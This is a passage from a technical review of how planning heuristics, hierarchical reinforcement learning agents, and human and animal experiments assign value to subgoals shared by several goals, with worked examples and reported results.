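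Greedy search can tolerate such inflated estimates because it uses only their order. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence that simple sums preserve order well. It estimates a problem's difficulty by adding up the rounds of relaxed actions needed to reach each unmet goal. Ranking problems by this sum closely matched ranking them by the length of their shortest plan, with a mean score of 0.931 across several sets of problems. But a planner has to rank neighbouring states of the same problem, where small errors matter more than they do in ranking whole problems.

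Correcting the overcount can make a planner worse. *Subgoaling Relaxation-based Heuristics for Numeric Planning with Infinite Actions* (Aso-Mollar, Aineto and colleagues, 2025) compared an additive heuristic with a corrected version on problems where the agent also chooses quantities, such as how many litres to pour. If one subgoal needs an action three times and another needs it five times, the additive heuristic counts eight repetitions, while the corrected version counts only the larger number, five. Five is right if both subgoals can use the same repetitions, but too low if each uses up what the action produces.

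The additive heuristic solved 242 of 280 problems and the corrected one solved 218. At least one of the two solved 261. The correction helped most in a drone task with continuous quantities, where it raised the number solved from 2 to 13 out of 20. It hurt most in a crafting task based on the game *Terraria*, where the number solved fell from all 40 to 7. Excluding that task, the corrected heuristic solved 211 problems and the additive one solved 202.

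Aso-Mollar and colleagues suggest that two errors may balance. Their method is optimistic about the agent's choice of quantities, which makes its estimates for plans too low, and overcounting raises them again. This fits some of the results, but they didn't vary the two errors independently. The robot with the draining battery shows that such a balance is possible, because the relaxation leaves out one charge and the additive heuristic adds it back.

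### Dividing the cost of a shared action

A planner that must find a cheapest plan can't rely on errors cancelling out, because a single overestimate can cause A\* search to return a more expensive plan. In 2005, Haslum, Bonet and Geffner showed how to add estimates without overcounting in *New Admissible Heuristics for Domain-Independent Planning*. They divide the actions into separate groups and calculate one estimate per group, counting only the costs of the actions in that group. Each action's cost counts in only one estimate, so the sum is admissible.

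For example, stacking ten blocks from a table into a tower takes nine moves. Each block by itself takes one move to place, so the max heuristic gives 1. If each group contains the moves of a single block, the nine estimates of 1 add up to the correct total of 9.

Later versions, called cost partitioning, can divide the cost of a single action between estimates. Half the cost of charging could go to the delivery and half to the photographs, giving 3.5 + 5.5 = 9. In the road network, dividing the cost of the road to the junction equally makes the route through it cost 2 + 2 = 4 for each destination. If the costs of the other roads are also divided suitably, the total is 8, so this method can account for the saving that the relaxed-plan heuristic leaves out.

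The best division depends on the state, and calculating it takes time. In *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning*, Barral, Cappart and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict good divisions. Its outputs always divide each action's cost exactly, so even a poor prediction can't cause an overestimate. The best version solved 137 of 348 problems, while a planner that calculated the best division in every state solved 157 and one that used a faster approximate rule solved 285. With the learned divisions, the planner often examined fewer states than with the simplest rule, but evaluating each state took too long.

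### Merging finished plans

A program can plan for each goal separately and then combine the plans, instead of estimating what the goals share. Yang, Nau and Hendler (1992), in *Merging Separately Generated Plans with Restricted Interactions*, call a set of actions mergeable if one combined action can achieve their useful effects for less than their total cost.

In their main example, John wants bread and milk. The bakery and the dairy are each one mile from his home and 1.5 miles apart. Two separate trips cover 4 miles. A program can cut this to 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 3.5 miles by merging the drive home from one shop with the drive out to the other. But a grocery store 1.25 miles from his home sells both. Going there for only one item takes 2.5 miles instead of 2, but the same 2.5-mile trip is enough to buy both. A planner that keeps only the best plan for each goal can't find this solution.

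Planning for each goal separately can greatly reduce the search. Suppose there are two goals, each needing five steps with four choices at every step. Searching for the plans separately means considering about 2 × 4⁵ = 2,048 sequences. Searching for both together means eight choices at each of ten steps, or about a billion sequences. Yang and colleagues show that the reduction remains exponential when the plans interact, provided the interactions are of certain limited kinds and don't make the plans incompatible.

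When each goal has one plan, merging is straightforward under two conditions. The actions must fall into classes, with any actions in the same class able to merge and no merging across classes. The classes must also have a consistent order, so that if some drilling has to come before some boring, no boring has to come before any drilling. The program can then find the lowest-cost plan that merging can produce by merging everything in each class, in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of actions.

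Without a consistent order, one merger can prevent another, and finding the optimal combination of mergers is NP-hard. For example, John can shop at the bakery or the dairy first, and each order allows one merger but rules out the other. HTN planners that share tasks are similarly restricted when methods list the same steps in different orders.

With several plans per goal, the problem is NP-hard even under both conditions, because the program has to choose which plans to combine. Yang and colleagues search through the combinations, using a lower bound on the final cost to discard most of them. They illustrate the choice with two holes in a block of metal. Drilling the second hole with a twist drill and then boring it costs 4, while using a spade drill costs 4.5. But the first hole needs a spade drill anyway, so using one for both saves a tool change. With the costs they list, the total is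 7 instead of 7.5. (The totals printed in the paper are half a unit lower, but the comparison is the same.)

They tested the search on 81 randomly specified holes, with up to three plans for each, and ran 450 trials for each number of holes. For 18 holes, the search space had about 250 million nodes, and the program expanded 250 on average. With each extra hole, the number expanded grew by a factor of about 1.4 and the search space by about 2.9. These figures measure how quickly the program finds good mergers, not how much money the mergers save in a workshop.

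### Finding common subgoals while acting

Many agents don't have finished plans to merge. An agent built with JACK, a commercial platform, chooses a plan from a library for each subgoal as it goes. X-JACK, an extended version, looks for steps that can help with several goals as the agent runs. It also looks for conflicts over resources and for cases where steps towards one goal would undo another.

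The approach, which goes back to work published in 2003, summarises what each goal will involve before the agent has chosen all its plans. A definite effect will occur whichever plans the agent chooses, while a potential effect occurs only under some choices. If every delivery plan and every photography plan charges the battery, the agent can rely on charging as a common subgoal and arrange its work so that one charge serves both goals. If only some photography plans need a charge, whether the two goals can share one depends on which plan the agent chooses later.

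This method merges whole plans and doesn't look for duplicate actions inside them. So the Mars rover described earlier would connect to Earth twice if connecting were one action within a longer plan. It could share the connection if its designer made "connected to Earth" a subgoal with its own plan.

The developers compared X-JACK with ordinary JACK in 2011, in stress tests and in situations closer to real applications. The extra reasoning took little time, even with large numbers of interactions between goals, and produced a statistically significant benefit even when there were relatively few interactions.

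### From cost to value

Running a heuristic with and without a subgoal estimates the subgoal's marginal value. Suppose the robot again has a spare battery pack, and fitting it takes 4 units of effort while charging takes 3. The relaxed-plan estimate is 9 with charging available and 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 without it, so charging is worth 1, which is correct if a charge or a spare pack lasts all day. The additive estimates are 12 and (4 + 2) + (4 + 4) = 14, so charging appears to be worth 2. With a hundred errands, it would appear to be worth 100 instead of 1. The robot makes the right choice in each case, so a test that counts solved problems can't detect the error. The error would matter if the robot used the estimate to decide how much effort to put into protecting its charger.

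Most of these experiments also treat every goal as required, so a subgoal's value can affect how the agent pursues its goals but not which ones it pursues. The clearest exception is Keyder and Geffner's work with optional goals, where better treatment of shared steps produced the largest reduction in plan cost.

The tests of heuristics and plan merging keep the goals fixed while the planner works. Suppose instead that John has planned a trip to the grocery store and then finds that he already has bread. The best plan is now to go to the dairy, which makes the trip half a mile shorter. A program that kept the original plans for each goal could find this plan by merging them again, but one that kept only the merged plan would still send him to the grocery store.

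## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents: reusing options for many goals

When a goal changes, a planner can discard its old plan and search again, but a learning agent may have spent thousands of episodes fitting its values to the old goals. The agent can revalue a shared subgoal more quickly if it keeps the goals separate from what it has learned.

### Passing rewards down a subtask graph

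Sohn, Oh and Lee (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Zero-shot Generalization with Subtask Dependencies*, gave an agent a graph of subtasks with a reward and a set of preconditions for each. The agent could already carry out every subtask, but it had to choose which to do next, with a limited number of steps to collect reward. Preconditions can contain AND, OR and NOT. For example, lighting a furnace requires firewood or coal. A subtask can have its own reward and also be a precondition of others, which makes it both a top-level goal and a subgoal.

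Their reward-propagation policy starts by splitting each reward. The agent gets half for meeting a subtask's preconditions and half for doing the subtask:

U = ½ · Σ rᵢ(xᵢ + eᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for subtask i, xᵢ is 1 once the agent has done it, and eᵢ is 1 once its preconditions hold. Because eᵢ jumps straight from 0 to 1, it shows no progress while several preconditions are still missing. Sohn and colleagues therefore replace AND and OR with smooth curves, so that eᵢ becomes a quantity ẽᵢ that rises gradually. The credit for subtask k is then the slope of U:

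credit(k) = ½ · r_k + ½ · Σ rᵢ · ∂ẽᵢ/∂x_k

The higher a subtask's credit, the more likely the agent is to choose it.

We can apply this to the robot with a delivery worth 10, photographs worth 6 and a charge with a reward of −3. If charging is the only precondition of each errand, the constants from one of their two test games give a slope of 0.291. The credit for charging is then ½ × 10 × 0.291 = 1.46 from the delivery and 0.87 from the photographs. Adding half of charging's own reward gives 2.33 − 1.5 = 0.83, compared with 0 for a useless subtask. Credit from two parents adds up, as it should when they lead to separate rewards, but the smoothing shrinks it. With only the delivery, charging has a credit of −0.04, slightly less than the useless subtask, even though charging and delivering would gain 7.

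The credit for a subgoal also depends on which other preconditions are unmet. If the delivery has three preconditions and the agent has met none, the slope for charging is only 0.022. It returns to 0.291 once the other two are met.

In the earlier diamond, a job worth 10 needs A and B, and both need X. The published formula passes credit only to direct preconditions. If A and B have no rewards of their own, X gets nothing, so the formula misses the job instead of counting it twice. If we extended the formula to pass credit through A and B as well, the chain rule would add up both paths, as a path sum does. With the same constants, however, each link would multiply the credit by at most 0.37, and a whole diamond would multiply it by at most 2 × 0.37² ≈ 0.27. The credit would therefore shrink with depth instead of doubling at every diamond.

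Cancelling a parent takes effect at the next decision, without retraining. If the owner sets the delivery's reward to zero, the credit that charging receives from its parents falls from 2.33 to 0.87.

Sohn and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate this policy, then improved the network with reinforcement learning. The network's input includes the map, so it can account for how long each subtask will take. They tested both agents on two games. Mining is based on crafting recipes from Minecraft, with 200 graphs for training and 440 new ones for testing. Playground has randomly generated graphs, some of them deeper than any in training. Playground scores run from 0 for random choices to 1 for the best possible policy, while Mining scores are average total rewards.

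| Agent | Playground, 4 layers | Playground, 6 layers | Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.820 | 0.527 | 8.19 |
| Reward propagation | 0.721 | 0.424 | 6.16 |
| Largest immediate reward | 0.164 | 0.228 | 3.39 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 2.79 |

In Mining, the agent that chose the largest immediate reward collected string and made a bow, while the other two worked towards the stone pickaxe they needed to gather better materials. In one example, the network started with a subtask that had a negative reward because many other subtasks depended on it. This is the right behaviour for a shared subgoal, and the network managed it on graphs it had never seen. On Playground, the network did about as well as a search that simulated roughly 32,000 steps.

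### Storing features instead of values

An agent using successor features predicts what will happen separately from how much reward that will bring, so its predictions stay valid when the reward changes. André Barreto and colleagues developed the method in 2017, building on Peter Dayan's 1993 work.

The designer first describes rewards as a weighted sum of features, r = φ · w. The vector φ records what happened in a step, such as a completed delivery, and w gives the worth of each feature. For a policy π, the agent learns the total of each feature that it can expect:

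ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The action value for any goal is then

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

The same works for an option followed by a fixed policy. Suppose charging costs 3 and each errand then needs a drive costing 2. The features are deliveries made, sets of photographs taken and cost. With no discounting, the robot stores four courses of action:

| Course of action | ψ | Both goals, w = (10, 6, −1) | Delivery withdrawn, w = (0, 6, −1) | Both withdrawn, w = (0, 0, −1) |
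|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, do both errands | (1, 1, 7) | 9 | −1 | −7 |
| Charge, deliver | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | −5 | −5 |
| Charge, photograph | (0, 1, 5) | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| Stay in the dock | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the owner cancels the delivery, the robot changes one number in w, and every stored value is correct again. It switches to charging and photographing, and if the owner cancels those two goals as well, it stays in its dock.

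However, an old policy can have a lower value under a new goal than the best policy for that goal. In the first row, the value with the delivery withdrawn is −1 because the stored course of action still includes the wasted drive to the customer. If the robot had stored only the first two courses of action and staying put, it would stay in its dock and miss a gain of 1.

Generalized policy improvement reduces this problem. At every step, the agent uses the current w to compute the value of each action under each stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value under any policy. Barreto and colleagues proved that the resulting behaviour is at least as good as every stored policy if the values are exact.

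Suppose the robot has stored only a policy for each errand and one for staying put. With w = (10, 6, −1), it starts with the delivery, which is worth 5. Its battery is still charged afterwards, so the photographs need only a drive and are worth 6 − 2 = 4. The robot therefore takes them too and earns 9 in total, more than any stored policy would earn. It uses one charge for both errands without having practised them together.

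But it valued charging at 5, the largest of the separate values, until it had made the delivery. If both errands are worth 4, each stored errand has a value of 4 − 5 = −1, so the robot never leaves its dock, even though doing both would earn 8 − 7 = 1. Storing a policy for the combination corrects this tree-by-tree mistake, but that is impractical when there are many errands.

In one of Barreto and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected several kinds of objects in a building with four rooms, and the reward for each kind changed from time to time. Agents with successor features obtained much more reward than agents using ordinary Q-learning. In another experiment, a simulated two-joint arm practised reaching four target positions and could then reach others it had not trained on. These experiments directly test changing goals, but not how an agent revalues a subgoal that has lost one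 of its several parent goals. The method also needs features that cover the new goal, so a robot whose features don't include electricity use can't respond properly to a goal of saving electricity.

### Serving several goals with one action

Generalized policy improvement follows one stored policy at a time, even if a slightly different action would help with several goals. In *Coarticulation in Markov Decision Processes*, Rohanimanesh, Platt and colleagues looked for such actions. Their agent ranks its goals and, for each one, lists every action that makes progress on average and is close enough to optimal. It starts with the list for the most important goal, then keeps only the actions that also appear on the next goal's list. If none do, it skips that goal and tries the next one.

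A number ε sets the tolerance. With ε = 0.9, if the most important goal is nine steps away by the best route, the agent accepts an action only if it can still reach that goal in at most ten steps on average. The robot could therefore pass the charger on its way to a customer if the detour is small. The agent won't exceed that limit for less important goals, however many there are. This protects the most important goal, but the agent may pass up a longer detour that would serve a hundred others.

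On a 10-by-10 grid with four target locations, the agent reached all the targets in fewer steps than an agent that pursued them one at a time, from every starting position. It still took fewer steps when Rohanimanesh and colleagues varied the number of targets from 2 to 50. Some flexibility in choosing routes helped, but performance fell again when ε was below 0.85 because the agent accepted poorer routes.

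### Reaching a subgoal in the right way

Many hierarchical agents give their lower level only the current subgoal. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *A tale of two goals*, study what goes wrong when that subgoal leaves out something the next one needs. For example, if a subgoal specifies a car's position but not its direction, the car can reach it quickly but have no room left to turn.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at each subgoal and γ = 0.95. It can reach a junction in 10 steps and end up facing a wall, or in 12 steps and end up facing the next subgoal, which is another 10 steps away. An agent that considers only the junction compares 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 with 0.95¹² = 0.54 and takes the faster route. An agent that considers both subgoals compares 0.60 with 0.95¹² + 0.95²² = 0.86 and takes the slower one.

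The junction is a shared subgoal if some destinations are to its left and others to its right. The best way to reach it depends on which destination the agent is heading for. A MAXQ subtask has one policy for all its callers, so it can't adapt to the destination. Serris and colleagues give the policy a second goal as input. This gives the policy enough information about its caller to prepare for what comes next.

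*A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2025), an earlier version of the work, directly compared agents that saw one goal with agents that saw two. A simulated car started in a central hallway and had to reach five destinations through a sequence of subgoals. The agent that saw only the current subgoal reached 20% of the destinations, and the agent that saw only the final destination reached slightly more than half. Both agents that saw two goals reached all five. When the task was to move a cart while balancing a pole on it, the agent that saw only the current subgoal usually succeeded but took longer, because it had learned to stop at each target and so slowed down at every intermediate position.

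The 2026 experiments varied how far ahead the second goal was. The planner still supplied the whole sequence, and the policy prepared for the next two, three or four goals, or for all of them. The table gives the average final success rates over 50 training runs.

| Task | Two goals | Three | Four | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a hallway | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ball in a maze | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
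| Cart and pole | 99% | 90% | 77% | 78% |
| Walking humanoid | 46% | 18% | 18% | 0% |

In the hallway, the two-goal agent needed about 63,000 steps to reach a 99% success rate, while the agent that prepared for the whole sequence needed about 125,000. Preparing for every goal slows learning because rewards from distant goals take longer to affect the agent's estimates and the policy has to learn about many more pairs of goals, although in principle it can only help. Serris and colleagues note that two goals aren't always enough, since an agent could reach both in a way that rules out a third. They also used an expert planner to supply the subgoals, so they didn't test sequences that are poor or change during training.

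### Adding up the values of subgoals

*VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same short-sightedness without giving the policy any subgoals. In one of its kitchen tasks, a robot has to put a kettle and then a mug on a tray. A policy trained only on the current subgoal put the kettle where it left no room for the mug, and the robot knocked the kettle off the counter when it tried to place the mug.

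In VADAR, short for value disaggregation, a network called the critic estimates a separate value for each subgoal g. A single policy then learns to maximise a weighted sum:

Q_agg(s, a) = Σ w(g) · Q(s, a, g)

The weights are 0 or 1 and depend on what the robot has completed. The default rule, "next-future", leaves out the subgoals the robot can work on now and includes all the subgoals that come after them. In the kettle task, the robot therefore gets credit for grasping the kettle only if the grasp helps with the later steps. When only the final subgoal is left, the rule includes it.

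The rule also works when the prerequisites form a directed acyclic graph. In a task with two robot arms, one arm removes a lid, then grasps and lifts an object, while the other grasps some rubbish and puts it in a bin. The first arm can hand over the object only after both arms have finished these steps, and the second arm then puts it in a target bin. The sum includes each later subgoal once, however many paths lead to it, so a subgoal's weight can't double each time two paths split and rejoin.

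The sum can still count one benefit several times. At the start, it contains five subgoals: object grasped, object lifted, rubbish in bin, object handed over and object in target bin. Each one's value falls by about 1 for every step of delay. If removing the lid one step late delays everything that depends on it, four values fall, so the sum falls by about 4 even though the task ends only one step later. A one-step delay in grasping the rubbish lowers the sum by about 3. Splitting "object lifted" into two subgoals would increase the drop for the lid to about 5 without changing the task. The weight of an early step therefore depends partly on how finely the designer divides the later ones. However, this weight grows only by addition, and each subgoal's term leaves the sum when the robot completes it.

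Adding up subgoal rewards can cause worse problems when an agent chooses its own subgoals. *DHP* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) describes an agent that repeatedly splits a task in two by proposing a state in between. If the agent earned the sum of the rewards for reachable subtasks, it could propose its starting point as a subgoal and collect a reward without making progress. *DHP* instead values a split by the worse of its two halves, so an easy subtask can't make up for an impossible one. Its plans are trees, though, and it doesn't combine the value of a step that appears in two branches.

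Saxena and colleagues fixed the subgoals in advance and tested VADAR on nine simulated robot tasks. They compared it with agents that pursued only the current subgoal, had no subgoal information, or learned a reward by comparing successful and failed attempts. VADAR was the only method that learned to load a dishwasher reliably. When the task was to put a pan and a sponge in a sink and turn on the tap, its success rate was nearly double that of the best alternative. On some shorter tasks, it did about as well as agents that pursued only the current subgoal. These included the two-armed task when the researchers used their strongest learning algorithm.

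VADAR did no better than the existing methods when its policy used only the value of the current subgoal, so its gains depended on looking ahead. But on several tasks, a policy that used only the final subgoal's value did almost as well as one that used the weighted sum, provided the critic had also learned the intermediate values. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning to predict the subgoals, regardless of how much weight they had in the robot's choices.

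The critic also improved a policy that received no further training. At each step the policy proposed four short sequences of actions, and the critic picked the one with the highest value. This raised the success rate from 23% to 55% on the kettle task and from 32% to 77% on a task of hanging a tool on a frame. A critic trained only on the final reward achieved 23% and 44%. But when VADAR's critic could choose among 64 sequences, success fell to 22% and 40%. Saxena and colleagues suggest that with more sequences to choose from, the critic more often picks actions unlike any it has learned about.

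### Choosing subgoals by how often tasks use them

In most of these experiments, designers supplied the subgoals. Option-discovery methods try to find subgoals automatically, some by counting how often different tasks use the same states. In 2002 Martin Stolle and Doina Precup trained an agent on many randomly chosen navigation tasks. They counted how often its routes passed through each state and made the most visited states the targets of new options.

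This score tends to favour bottlenecks. Suppose two rooms have nine places each and share one doorway, and each task is to travel between two different places chosen at random. Of the 153 possible pairs, 81 are in different rooms, so 53% of tasks use the doorway. But if 90% of tasks stay within one room, only 10% use the doorway, and a central spot in a busy room could score higher. Like POWER, the score depends on which goals the designer counts.

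The count also doesn't measure marginal value. Suppose we add a second doorway, and every crossing through it takes one step more than through the first. All the shortest routes still use the first doorway, so its score stays at 53%. But closing it would now add only one step per crossing, an average of 0.53 steps per task. The count doesn't account for substitutes, just as a path sum didn't account for the robot's spare battery pack.

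We couldn't judge how useful a doorway option is from the doorway's value alone, even if we measured that value perfectly. Options can speed up learning or planning, but an agent that has finished learning can do equally well without them because they consist of ordinary actions. An option that few tasks need can slow both learning and planning by adding another choice for the agent to explore.

Sharma and colleagues instead have the agent choose new subgoals for each task. A plan scores higher when it needs fewer levels of splitting, which encourages the agent to split a task about halfway rather than at a state that many other tasks use. In a building with 25 rooms, the agent succeeded more often and took fewer steps than earlier methods. Good subgoals therefore don't have to be shared by many tasks, at least for this kind of navigation.

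### Which experiments changed the parents

The Mining graphs come closest to varying how many parents a subgoal has. Sohn and colleagues made them by removing products that nothing else required, so the same tool or material could serve more goals in one graph than in another. But they reported only averages over all the test graphs, which can't show whether the agent gave too much weight to subgoals with many parents. The coarticulation experiments varied how many goals the agent pursued at once, but not how many of those goals depended on a particular subgoal.

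Saxena and colleagues trained agents to push a T-shaped block into position while avoiding an obstacle, and varied the relative weight of avoiding the obstacle from 0.1 to 10. At weights of 5 or more, an agent that learned a single combined value almost never succeeded, while one that learned a separate value for each goal still made progress. Because they trained a new agent for each weight, the experiment tests how well agents learn different goals, not how a trained agent responds when a goal changes.

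None of these experiments removed one of a shared subgoal's parent goals from a trained agent, kept the others, and measured how much the agent would still give up for the subgoal. The designs suggest that the results would differ greatly. An agent using reward propagation or successor features would revalue the subgoal at its next decision, provided somebody updated the rewards. A trained VADAR policy doesn't take goals as input, so it would behave as before until somebody retrained it, regardless of how many parent goals the subgoal had.

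## Experiments with people and animals

Animal researchers have come closer to the missing test. They can teach a pigeon to work for a token that can be exchanged for either food or water, make one of the two freely available, and measure how hard the bird still works for the token. Psychologists have varied the number of goals that a means serves, and have stopped rewarding a goal to see whether people still favour it. Researchers can't inspect a stored value as a programmer can, so they infer it from choices, speed and effort.

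### Tokens for food, water or either

In 1936 Wolfe let three chimpanzees choose between yellow poker chips, which they could exchange for water, and black ones, which they could exchange for peanuts. After 16 hours without food or without water, all three generally chose the chips for whichever they lacked. Unlike either kind of chip, money buys both food and water. The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued in 1953 that such generalized reinforcers should be stronger than single-purpose ones, because at any moment a person is likely to want at least one of the things they can be exchanged for.

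*Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014) describes a test with six pigeons of a token that serves more than one goal. The birds pecked a key to light small lamps, which served as tokens. They could later exchange green tokens for food, red for water and white for either. A white token buys only one reward, unlike a battery charge that lasts for two errands, so its value should be the larger of the two rewards, not their sum. If food is worth 10 to the bird and water 6, a white token is worth 10, while a path sum would give 16. If the bird already has all the food it wants, a white token is worth 6, the same as a red one.

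In one experiment, the birds had free food outside the sessions but had to work for water. Red and white tokens each took one peck to earn. When the birds could choose between them, they earned an average of 3.65 white tokens for every red one, although they exchanged nearly all the white tokens for water. White tokens may therefore have kept some value from their link with food, even though food was no longer scarce. But the ratio ranged from 0.35 to 10.04 among the six birds, and DeFulio and colleagues advise caution. In a second experiment with the same birds, the researchers found no consistent preference when all tokens took one peck.

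The experimenters then changed how many pecks each token required. With food scarce, the five surviving birds stopped earning single-purpose tokens when these took 25 pecks each. It took up to 100 pecks per token to reduce their earning of white tokens as much. Part of this difference probably arose because, for half of each session, a bird could earn only water tokens or white ones, so white tokens were then its only source of food.

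In *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons*, Andrade and Hackenberg (2017) made both food and water scarce for four of the same birds. When every token took five pecks, three birds earned mostly white tokens, which could be exchanged for either food or water, and the fourth earned mostly single-purpose ones. The researchers then raised the requirement for all tokens on the food side of the chamber to 50 pecks, or 100 for one bird. The birds earned white tokens on the water side, where they still took five pecks, and walked across to exchange them for food. When tokens on the water side required more pecks, most birds did the reverse, though the shift was smaller. Although the requirements rose at least tenfold, the number of tokens the birds earned fell by only 18%.

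Andrade and Hackenberg then removed most of the need for tokens by giving the birds free food and water between sessions. Average earnings fell from 236 tokens per session to 44. The remaining 44 aren't good evidence of detached value, since the birds could still exchange each token for food or water. When they could no longer exchange the tokens for anything, their earnings dropped to low levels within a few sessions, as one would expect if a token's value is a stored estimate that experience corrects. The experiment didn't test whether the birds kept earning white tokens, which had two uses, for longer than the others.

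Across both studies, Andrade and Hackenberg report that birds preferred white tokens in 32 of 40 comparisons at equal prices. Because the second study reused birds from the first, it is weaker evidence than an independent replication. Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, used six new birds and got a different ranking. They raised prices step by step and estimated the price beyond which a bird's total effort would start to fall. On their adjusted scale, that price was 331 for food tokens, 215 for white tokens and 99 for water tokens. In direct choices, the birds also preferred food tokens to white ones, and white ones to water tokens.

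A token's value depended more on what else the bird could earn than on the number of rewards the token could be exchanged for. When the alternative was a food token, the birds exchanged most of their white tokens for water, and when it was a water token, they exchanged most of them for food. A white token was therefore valuable mainly for the reward the other token couldn't provide, as marginal value predicts. Exchanging a white token also took one extra peck, but this hardly matters when a token already takes hundreds of pecks.

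### Values attached to goals

People can't compare every goal they might pursue. Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, proposed that people choose goals partly by habit and then plan how to reach them. Kool et al. (2018), in a chapter that Cushman co-wrote, give the example of a journalist. "Obtain interviews" was a valuable goal yesterday and will be again today, so it makes sense to store its value. But reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a dissident, so the journalist has to plan those afresh.

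To find out whether people store value in this way, Cushman and Morris had to separate a goal's stored value from its current usefulness. On each trial, participants chose between two of four possible actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and the other two usually led to a red one. Every action also had the same small chance of leading to a green state.

Suppose somebody chooses action 1, lands on green by chance and gets a large reward. The blue state played no part in the reward, and since all four actions are equally likely to lead to green, the reward gives no reason to prefer any one of them. The person's next choice shows what they have assigned the value to.

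| How the person chooses | Action 1 after the reward | Action 3 after the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plans from the task's structure | No more likely | No more likely |
| Stores value on actions | More likely | No more likely |
| Stores value on goals | More likely | More likely |

Across several experiments, participants became more likely to choose action 3, apparently because they had credited the goal of reaching blue with a reward that blue didn't produce. Kool et al. report the direction of this effect but not its size or the number of participants, so we can't tell from their account how often a stored value would outweigh a clear reason to choose something else. They predict that people would rely less on stored values when more is at stake. In a related task, people planned more when rewards were five times as large, but only if planning improved their results.

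The blue state served only one further goal, earning a reward, so the task shows how a subgoal's value can diverge from its usefulness but not whether serving more goals makes this worse. It need not, because if a person stores a running average of the rewards that follow a goal, choosing that goal for ten purposes instead of one doesn't raise the average. The average does rise if achieving the goal once serves several purposes, but then the goal really is more useful.

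People can also correct a stored value without repeating the choice that produced it. In experiments that Gershman, Markman and Otto published in 2014, participants first learned that action A was better than action B. They then learned, separately, that the state A led to was worse than the one B led to. When they returned to the first choice, they had shifted towards B, even though the instructions said that only the first choice would now count. A short rest beforehand increased the shift, and a distracting task during the second stage of learning reduced it. Kool et al. suggest that people update stored values as they mentally replay possible sequences. If so, a subgoal's value could lag behind a change in its parent goal because the person hasn't had time to think.

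Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, studied whether rewards still affect performance after they stop. Their 86 participants judged moving, coloured shapes by colour, shape or direction, and a symbol showed which rule to use on each trial. Correct answers had an 85% chance of earning a reward under one rule and a 15% chance under the other two. Participants then completed a final 192 trials, knowing that there would be no more rewards. They were still 1.7% faster with the rule that had been rewarded more often, and their odds of answering correctly were 1.15 times as high, enough to raise accuracy from 74% to about 77%.

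If the favoured rule had become a rigid habit, it should have made the others harder to use, but Ballard and colleagues found no reliable sign that it did. The symbol also dictated the goal on every trial, so the experiment measured how well people carried out a goal, not whether they would have chosen it. It also never penalised people for being good at the old rule.

Rats provide the classic evidence of behaviour that outlives its purpose. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* describes experiments in which researchers let rats eat their fill of a reward and then tested whether they still worked for it. Moderately trained rats adapted easily, but overtrained rats kept working. Most experiments with people have not found that more practice has this effect. In the standard explanation, which *Hierarchical Action Control* sets out, a rat at first presses a lever because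 of the result it expects, but training strengthens a direct link from the situation to the action until that link takes over. A rat that keeps pressing may therefore place no value on the lever. Detached value would be easier to infer if the rat also found new ways to reach the lever or gave up something else for it.

### When extra goals make a means look weaker

Adding a parent goal can also make a shared subgoal seem less useful. Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski reported in 2007 that when people learned that a means served an additional goal, they rated it as less effective for the goal they already had in mind. In one experiment, people who had used a pen both to write and as a laser pointer were less likely to choose it when they only needed to write. The researchers called this effect dilution and proposed that linking a means to more goals weakens its association in memory with each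 one.

The means can still gain value overall. Suppose somebody thinks exercise has an 80% chance of helping them lose weight, which they value at 10, so exercise is worth 8 to them. They then learn that it also strengthens bones, which they also value at 10, and now put each chance at 60%. Exercise is now worth 6 + 6 = 12 to them. The total would have fallen only if the two chances had added up to less than 80%. But if exercise really has an 80% chance of achieving each goal, its correct value is 16, so the person undervalues it.

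Now suppose the person stops caring about their bones but still puts the chance of losing weight at 60%. Exercise is then worth 6, less than before they heard about bones. Gaining a parent goal and then losing it has lowered the value of the means, which is the opposite of detached value. The pen experiment fits this pattern.

*Diluting Identity*, a dissertation with four studies, concerns the reverse arrangement, in which several means serve one goal. It treats social groups as means, and its first two studies found that people identified less with a group when they had in mind other groups that served the same purpose. This finding is not a replication of the earlier result, and it is easier to justify, because losing a group matters less if another would do just as well.

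People also seem to value a goal less when they see it as a step towards another. UCLA Anderson Review's *Free Shipping* describes six experiments in which Franklin Shaddy and Ayelet Fishbach found that people invest less time and money in such prerequisites. For example, people may put more effort into dieting for its own sake than into dieting to run five kilometres faster. Some discount is reasonable, because the diet improves the running time only if the training works too. But when everything else is in place, a prerequisite that the agent can't replace is worth as much as the whole goal, and an agent generally reluctant to invest in prerequisites would undervalue it.

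### One action for several subgoals

Someone who breaks a problem into subgoals and works on them one at a time can miss an action that advances two of them. Correa, Callaway and colleagues asked in *Compositional subgoal representations* whether people avoid this by pursuing several subgoals together. They compared three models of human planning. One pursued a single subgoal at a time, another searched a limited number of steps ahead without subgoals, and the third could combine subgoals and look for actions that served more than one.

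The third model explained people's behaviour best. People could pursue only a limited number of subgoals at once, and the limit varied from person to person. Somebody with a low limit might notice that one trip serves two errands but miss that a slightly longer trip would serve five. They would undervalue widely shared subgoals, just as an agent does when it keeps a separate goal tree for each errand. The published abstract doesn't give the sample size or say how much better the third model was, so it is hard to say how often people miss such opportunities.

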